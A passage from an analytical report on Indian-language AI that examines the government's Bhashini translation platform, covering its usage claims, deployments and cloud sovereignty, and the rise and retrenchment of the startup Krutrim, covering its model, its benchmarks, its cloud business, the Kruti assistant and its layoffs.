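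It is much harder to say how many people this helped. The question about rain takes three inferences, so 15 million inferences a day would cover at most 5 million such questions. A web page might need dozens, one for each heading and button, even if the visitor reads only one line, but a single translated announcement can reach a whole crowd. The count is a reasonable measure of computing workload, but it doesn't show whether people understood the result or got the service they wanted.

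Bhashini's claims about how many people it has reached are even less useful. In its 2024 presentation, the division said it had assisted 110 million farmers through PM Kisan, a cash-payment scheme, and served more than 200 million people through a train enquiry system. These look like the programmes' total user numbers. For the train system, Bhashini's listed contribution was supporting nine languages and putting 20,000 station and train names into other scripts.

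The presentation also says Bhashini had translated about 4,200 complaints on the government's grievance portal, which comes closer than its other figures to counting how often the service helped someone. A month later, PIB reported that 250,000 complainants a year were using the portal's regional-language facility. The larger figure may include people who filed in their own language but whose complaints Bhashini never translated.

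### Hospitals, websites and meetings

At JIPMER, a public hospital in Puducherry, doctors can dictate case histories, ward notes and discharge instructions into the hospital's record system. Army doctors can dictate notes in a similar way. At AIIMS, a leading public medical institute, Bhashini helps doctors talk to patients who speak another language. The division demonstrated all these uses at a health summit in November 2026, according to IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026). The article does not report any time saved or errors found.

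A mistake about a dose would be harder to catch in a translated conversation than in dictation. A doctor who dictates can read the transcript before saving it, but neither person in a translated conversation can easily check what the other heard. The conversation also needs three models in each direction, while dictation needs only a speech recogniser.

A plug-in translates pages on government websites as visitors open them. A translation model may translate the name of a village as an ordinary word, so officials can upload a glossary of names and terms. For e-Gram Swaraj, a portal for village councils, the Digital India BHASHINI Division compiled about 250,000 names of villages and councils. In January 2025 Bhashini also helped expand e-Shram, the national register of informal workers, from four languages (English, Hindi, Kannada and Marathi) to 22 Indian languages.

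A tool called Shrutlekh transcribes and translates speeches live. By March 2026 organisers had used it in more than 100 sessions, including some at the India AI Impact Summit and a Reserve Bank of India seminar in Hindi. In October Bhashini provided live translation for a course in Mussoorie attended by civil servants from several countries, according to Odisha Diary's *Bhashini's Voice Beyond Borders* (2026). The Lok Sabha's secretariat wants similar help with its debates and records. It agreed in March 2025 to supply parliamentary data for training the tools, according to PIB's *Lok Sabha Secretariat and MeitY Sign MoU* (2025).

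Bhashini has also built a document translator for the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, whose reports need technical terms to be translated consistently. Staff still oversee the translations, according to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026).

Karnataka is at an earlier stage. At a workshop for officials on October 8, 2026, the state's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, said that Bhashini should make more than 700 public services easier to use, including in local dialects, according to webindia123's *Karnataka to leverage Bhashini AI to deliver citizen services in local languages* (2026). The announcement had no timetable. If the plan goes ahead, it will be an interesting test of Bhashini, because many people in the state speak Tulu or Beary, which are not scheduled languages.

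Kharge also said that AI "must be measured by the difference it makes" to people's lives, but nobody seems to have measured Bhashini that way. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that its voice tools had improved services for people who cannot read well, particularly in rural areas. Construction World's account of the reply includes no figures. A convincing test might compare how many people complete an e-Shram registration with and without the translation.

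### Official support and outside criticism

State governments have been enthusiastic about Bhashini. In January 2025 Tripura became the first north-eastern state to sign an agreement with it, and Maharashtra uses it in an app that advises farmers on sowing, pests and prices. But these are mostly decisions to adopt a centrally funded service, and they are weak evidence of how well it works.

There seems to be no independent test of Bhashini's full speech-to-speech pipeline. AI4Bharat's poor result on Odia speech about farming is some reason for caution, though Bhashini may use a different model for that task.

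Raizada, a research intern at the think tank IMPRI, gives the fullest outside criticism in *Digital India Bhashini (2022)*, warning that accents, dialects and complex sentences can cause mistranslation, and that languages such as Bodo, Santali and Kodava are especially difficult. Raizada also says that many of the people who most need the service lack a good internet connection or a suitable phone. These problems are plausible, but Raizada does not measure any of them.

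Bhashini tries to serve small languages mainly by collecting more data. Besides Bhasha Daan, it now has Granthika, a platform that guides people through recording and digitising written and oral material. The government also runs a separate service, Adi Vaani, for tribal languages such as Santali and Gondi. But some languages still get little attention. In February 2026 an MP asked what Bhashini and BharatGen were doing for the languages of Assam, including Bishnupriya Manipuri, which is not a scheduled language. The Ministry of Education named only two Assam languages, Assamese and Bengali, in its account of Bhashini's work there.

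Raizada also asks whether people who contribute their voices have properly consented. Officials tend to answer worries about data by pointing out that it stays in India. That may reassure people worried about foreign access, but it does not show that contributors understood how others would use their recordings.

The IT ministry also invited colleges and start-up incubators to bid for a programme to increase Bhashini's use across languages and regions, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Increase Adoption of Bhashini, Seeks Bids from Colleges and Universities*. The ministry evidently did not expect enough users to come on their own, at least at that point.

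### How sovereign the cloud is

In February 2026 the Indian company Yotta (2026) announced that Bhashini had moved to Yotta's data centres from a "global hyperscaler", one of the giant cloud companies. Yotta did not name the company, but it was very probably Microsoft, because *Overcoming the language barrier*, published by Microsoft, describes Bhashini running on Microsoft's Azure cloud with more than 300 models.

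The move took two to three months and involved 3.5 billion files. Yotta, the new host, says performance improved by up to 40% and costs fell by 20% to 30%. The change of host may not explain all of the gain because, according to Daily Excelsior, Yotta's engineers also rebuilt much of the software and installed Nvidia H100 processors.

The legal benefit is clearer, because US courts can order an American company to hand over data it holds abroad, while Yotta is an Indian company with data centres near Mumbai and Delhi. The new system also uses open-source components that can run on other clouds, which should make it easier for Bhashini to leave Yotta.

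Leaving Nvidia would be much harder. Besides Nvidia's processors, Bhashini uses Nvidia Cloud Functions (NVCF), software that distributes requests among processors and adjusts capacity to demand. Nvidia lets customers run NVCF on their own or a partner's machines, instead of in Nvidia's cloud, to keep data within a country, and Yotta is one of the partners that use it, according to Nvidia's *Global Public Sector*. Requests to Bhashini therefore probably stay in India, but Yotta's announcement did not mention NVCF, so it is not certain how Bhashini has set it up.

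If Nvidia withdrew its support, or the US government forced it to, Bhashini could lose software updates as well as new chips, and would have to replace NVCF. This dependence makes it hard to accept the official claim, repeated by News On AIR, that the cloud is "fully vendor- and cloud-agnostic".

Some of the models are foreign too. The chatbot that guided pilgrims at the 2025 Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu festival, used Bhashini to translate between 11 languages but relied on Meta's Llama for its answers. Since March 2026 Bhashini has also offered Sarvam's open models, so a similar chatbot could now use an Indian LLM.

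Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said in February that Bhashini was already "running fully on a sovereign AI cloud stack". In Yotta's announcement, Nag more accurately called the move a blueprint for future work "as we transition to a fully sovereign stack".

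## Krutrim: a language model, an assistant and a cloud

Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of Ola and of the scooter maker Ola Electric, started Krutrim in 2023. The company, whose name is Sanskrit for "artificial", set out to build its own models, cloud and eventually chips, whereas Bhashini runs other developers' models on another company's cloud.

Aggarwal was partly answering Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who visited India that June. Altman said that Indian startups trying to rival ChatGPT with a few million dollars would most likely fail, according to Sil in *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* reports more broadly that he said India should not aspire to make foundation models. Sil's version is mostly about money, so a company with enough of it might still succeed. On a podcast, Aggarwal summed up Altman's message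 in Hindi as *Tumse na ho payega* ("You won't be able to do it") and said Indians would one day go to the Bay Area and say the same.

In January 2024 Krutrim raised $50 million from Matrix (now Z47), a long-time investor in Ola, at a valuation of $1 billion. The valuation made it India's first AI "unicorn", a private startup worth at least $1 billion.

The chip plans began with Bodhi Computing, a design startup founded by former Intel staff, which Krutrim bought in 2023. In 2024 Aggarwal announced Bodhi-1, a chip for running language models, for 2026 and a more powerful successor for 2028. Krutrim also planned a small chip, probably for Ola's vehicles, and a general processor for data centres that might use designs from the British company Arm. Aggarwal wanted a leading foreign manufacturer to make the chips, possibly TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in Korea, according to TechPowerUp. Even if the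 plans had succeeded, India would have controlled the chips' design but still relied on a foreign company to make them.

### How the first model worked

*Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first model. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, including "hundreds of billions" in Indian languages. The team trained its own tokenizer on English and Indian languages but does not report how many tokens it saves.

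To produce each new token, a language model uses stored information about all the earlier ones. Krutrim's model does this with 48 attention heads in each layer, but groups of six heads share the same store, so it takes a sixth of the usual memory and the model is cheaper to run. The model also gives less weight to a token the further back it is. This method, called ALiBi, helps a model handle texts longer than those it was trained on, which in this case were at most 4,096 tokens.

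Training went through several stages:

1. **Pre-training:** the model learned to predict the next token in the 2 trillion tokens.
2. **Continual pre-training:** it learned from newer and better text. The team suggests mixing in about 25% of the original data so that the model doesn't forget what it already knows.
3. **Instruction tuning:** it practised tasks such as translation, summarising, coding and conversation, and learned to identify itself correctly as a chatbot.
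4. **Preference tuning:** it learned to favour better answers over worse ones, using about 20,000 examples on safety.

The preference stage used direct preference optimisation. For each answer, let Δ be the change in the logarithm of its probability, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ for the better answer − Δ for the worse one))

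where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts towards the better answer. The setting β, here 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model close to the frozen copy.

The team also found that the training data for a language needs both short and long texts. The model's Hindi was worse when the examples were too short, and it could fail to learn Gujarati when trained only on long ones.

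The reported amount of computing is plausible. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to correct the parameters, so the total should be

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²²

which is close to the 10²³ that Kallappa and colleagues report. They used Nvidia H100 chips. If each managed 400 trillion operations a second, or about 40% of its maximum, the run would take some 58,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 1,024 chips could finish it in two and a half days. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $175,000.

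Salaries, data and failed experiments must have cost far more than that, but a startup with $50 million could still afford to train a model of this size. Competing with OpenAI would have taken far more computing. Even Sarvam's later allotment of public computing time was about 300 times as large as this training run.

### What the benchmarks are worth

In English, Krutrim's model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had also trained on 2 trillion tokens. It scored higher on 10 of 16 tasks, and the paper gives its average score as 0.57, against 0.55 for Llama. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 0.51 to Llama's 0.47. It was worse at simple arithmetic, scoring 0.06 to Llama's 0.16.

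The printed averages, 0.569 and 0.552, don't quite match the table, where the scores for the 16 listed tasks average 0.561 and 0.545. Kallappa and colleagues mention 17 tasks in one place, so they may have left out a row. But to produce the printed averages, the missing task would have to be another win for Krutrim, making 11 wins instead of the 10 they claim. Krutrim's lead is about the same with either set of averages.

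The team left Llama 3 and Mistral 7B out of its comparison because those models had used much more computing and, it says, do poorly in Indian languages. This is reasonable for judging how well the team used its resources, but a developer choosing a model would want to know which one works best. The paper also has no results to support the claim about Indian languages.

On the Indian-language tests, most of which came from AI4Bharat, Krutrim was compared mainly with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Each range below covers six to eight languages. BERTScore measures how close two texts are in meaning, even if they use different words.

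| Task | Measure | Krutrim | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | BERTScore | 0.83–0.89 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Accuracy | 0.94–0.97 | 0.50–0.96 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.88–0.95 | 0.34–0.78 |
| Recognising a paraphrase | Accuracy | 0.61–0.97 | 0.34–0.78 |

The GPT-3.5 results for translation and paraphrase are identical in all seven languages, although the tasks and measures differ. Somebody evidently copied the row by mistake. It probably belongs to translation, because the paraphrase table has a Gujarati score for GPT-3.5 but none for Krutrim. If so, there is no usable comparison for paraphrase.

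Another weakness of the cause-and-effect test is its use of BERTScore, which can give a wrong option a fairly high score if it resembles the right one. Since the model chooses between two options, the obvious measure is how often it picks the right one.

The sentiment results look more solid because they use plain accuracy. Krutrim tied with GPT-3.5 in Hindi and was far ahead in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. But the paper's text gives the lead in Tamil and Telugu as more than 0.8 points, while its table shows about 0.43 and 0.42. With this many errors, the results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

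One of the paper's results suggests that the model still reasoned better in English. It got 54% of multiple-choice maths problems right when everything was in English, but only 40% to 43% when the team machine-translated the answer options into eight Indian languages. Translation errors may explain some of the gap.

### Getting facts right

Krutrim's first public chatbot made many factual mistakes. The instruction-tuned model initially gave false information on about a third of factual questions. To reduce these errors, the team connected it to web search and trained it to answer only from the sources it found, point out mistakes in the question, and decline if the sources had no answer.

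Staff then graded the answers to a set of real users' questions. Correct answers rose from 68.67% in the version Krutrim launched to 79.13% in a later version, while wrong answers fell from 18.93% to 7.47%. The share of answers in which the model declined or gave nothing relevant rose only from 12.4% to 13.4%, so errors fell mainly because the model got more questions right.

Two leading AI search engines, unnamed in the paper, scored 80.87% and 77.43% on the same questions. The more accurate one was wrong 19.17% of the time, so a cautious user might have preferred Krutrim. But the company's own staff graded the answers, and the paper does not give the number of questions.

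Few developers adopted Krutrim's models after the company published them for download. Outlook Business reported in January 2026 that the models had about a thousand downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with millions for popular models.

### The cloud and who pays for it

Krutrim's cloud rents out GPUs and provides tools for running AI models and other business software. Its first big customer was Ola. In May 2024 Aggarwal announced that Ola had moved all its work from Microsoft's Azure to Krutrim within a week, according to Outlook Business' *Ola Completes Transition from Azure to Krutim AI*. He offered a free year to other developers who left Azure and said more than 2,500 had signed up. The move may have been incomplete, since two years later Sil wrote that Ola Consumer, the ride-hailing business, was still expected to migrate.

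In February 2025 Aggarwal promised to invest ₹10,000 crore within a year, almost as much as the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Krutrim had already put more than ₹2,000 crore into computing clusters with Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Outlook Business' *Ola Krutrim to Invest Rs 10,000 Crore in Krutrim AI*. At an event that month, the Ola executive Navendu Agarwal acknowledged that Indian customers were not yet using GPUs much, even though they were available.

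By May 2026 Krutrim was presenting itself mainly as a cloud company. Its press release, published as Analytics Insight's *Krutrim Announces Strategic Pivot to AI Cloud Services, Reports 3X Revenue Growth* (2026), describes a cloud "built entirely in-house" that runs "without external dependencies". These claims are hard to reconcile with Krutrim's use of Nvidia's chips, and they conflict with its 2025 deal with Cloudera, an American data-software company. In AAP's *Krutrim Partners with Cloudera to Power AI-Driven Innovation in India*, a Cloudera executive said that Ola was already running critical work on the two companies' combined system, with help from Cloudera's specialists. The companies planned to offer the system to other Indian businesses.

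Krutrim may have replaced Cloudera's software by May 2026, or "in-house" may refer only to the layers beneath that software. In either case, Krutrim still depends on Nvidia.

Krutrim reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for the financial year 2025–26, three times the previous year's. It also reported its first annual profit, with a margin of over 10%, which implies a profit of roughly ₹30 crore or more. Its revenue was more than six times Sarvam's.

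Sil reports that Ola companies supplied almost 90% of Krutrim's ₹101.7 crore in revenue in 2024–25, which leaves about ₹10 crore from everyone else. The May press release claims that more than 25 large outside customers, including banks and telecom companies, have reserved most of the GPU capacity. It does not name them or say how much they paid.

If Ola's spending had stayed the same, outside revenue would have had to grow about twentyfold, to more than ₹200 crore. Outlook Business found no significant outside customers in an investigation published nine months into the financial year. Either many such customers arrived in the last few months of the year or Ola companies paid for much of the growth. The GPU reservations don't show which happened, because customers can reserve capacity for future use and GPUs are only part of the business.

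A founder who had used Krutrim's cloud told Sil that the company was too ambitious before its product had enough depth. The founder saw little reason for a business to choose it over Amazon, Microsoft or Google, except to save money early on.

### The Kruti assistant

On June 12, 2025, Krutrim launched Kruti, an assistant meant to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to The Week's *Ola's Krutrim launches agentic AI assistant Kruti* (2025), it could book cabs, order food, pay bills, create images and research topics, and it worked by voice or text in 13 Indian languages. It ran on Krutrim's second language model, which had 12 billion parameters, and on open-source models from other developers.

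Aggarwal had ordered a version of this product about a year earlier. Former staff told Outlook Business that the team worked long hours on it for 30 days, but that he seemed to have lost interest by the time it was ready. In early 2025 he wanted something like Perplexity, an American search engine that writes answers from web pages. A former executive said that this mostly required engineers who could connect existing open-source models, whereas Krutrim had hired people to collect data and train new ones.

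Outlook Business reported that Kruti had just over 100,000 downloads on Google Play by mid-December 2025. Google shows downloads in broad bands, so the true figure could have been several times higher, and some people used Kruti on the web or inside Ola's app. Even so, its audience was tiny compared with that of ChatGPT, which had more than 110 million users in India in September 2025. Business Today (2026) noted that Krutrim was also absent from India's big AI summit in February 2026.

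In April 2026 Kruti disappeared from the app stores and its website stopped working. A message on Ola's site said Kruti would return soon, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*. It was still offline when Sil wrote about it in May.

### Layoffs and the end of the model and chip work

Krutrim's language staff were among the first it laid off. In July 2025 it dismissed more than 100 people, mostly linguists working in ten languages including Telugu, Odia, Marathi and Tamil, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees Amid Slow Traction*. In September it cut about 50 more, among them transcribers in Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. This was its third round of layoffs that year, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*. Bhushan (2025), in *Krutrim's Layoffs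 Cloud the Future of Its Next AI Model Launch*, saw the cuts as a threat to the company's next model.

Reports of Krutrim's headcount conflict. Outlook Business put the linguistics team at about 600 before the layoffs and about 400 in September. Sil's sources counted just over 550 employees in the whole company in August. Outlook Business elsewhere says the company had shrunk by almost a fifth since May, which implies about 680 employees then. If 600 of them were linguists, only about 80 people were building the models, chips and cloud, which is hard to believe. The figure for linguists may include contractors left out of the company total.

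By March 2026 only 150 to 160 employees remained, according to Sil. The publicly reported layoffs account for only part of that drop, so many others must have resigned or been laid off without an announcement. Those who left include Chandra Khatri, the founding head of AI and a co-author of the paper on the first model, and Sambit Sahu, a co-founder of Bodhi Computing. Most of Bodhi's other staff also left. Krutrim has confirmed that it paused chip design in late 2025, and Sil reports that it has also paused work on large language models.

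Krutrim continued to cut staff after it became profitable. In July 2026 it dismissed another 20 to 25 people from product and engineering, after earlier cuts in sales and business operations, according to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026). That was about one in seven employees, if staff numbers had not changed since March. Krutrim did not confirm the number and said it periodically reviews its structure as priorities change.

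### What former staff and the company say went wrong

Former employees mostly blame Aggarwal's changes of direction and his deadlines. "He never focused on one thing at a time," one source told Sil. A senior cloud executive left because Aggarwal wanted Krutrim to do in six months what had taken Amazon's cloud business decades. Krutrim launched a rival to Google Maps without a sales team for it, so product managers had to sell it.

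High turnover made these problems worse. According to Outlook Business, new engineers sometimes spent weeks looking for the interfaces that connected Krutrim's systems, because the people who built them had left and there was little documentation. Sil reports that critics also called the workplace toxic, and that their concerns grew after a Krutrim engineer died by suicide in May 2025.

The company describes the same events as a deliberate choice. In its May 2026 press release, Krutrim says it moved money and staff to the cloud business, paused chip design to concentrate its resources, and no longer needs outside funding, including from its founder. Krutrim did not answer Sil's questions, and the Ola group declined to comment to Outlook Business.

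Krutrim's finances probably constrained the choice. According to media reports that Sil cites, the company was at one point spending $4 million to $5 million a month, enough to use up its original $50 million in about a year. It had hoped to raise another $500 million, then lowered the target to $300 million because investors showed little interest. By January 2026 it had announced no new outside investment since the first round, and Aggarwal had pledged some of his Ola Electric shares to borrow money for it. The ₹10,000 crore he had promised had not arrived either.

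Kashyap Kompella, a technology analyst, told Outlook Business that Aggarwal was also trying to turn around Ola Electric, and that each company needed his full attention. A more focused founder might have kept the staff together longer. But Krutrim could hardly have paid for competitive models, new chips and a national cloud all at once with the money it had.
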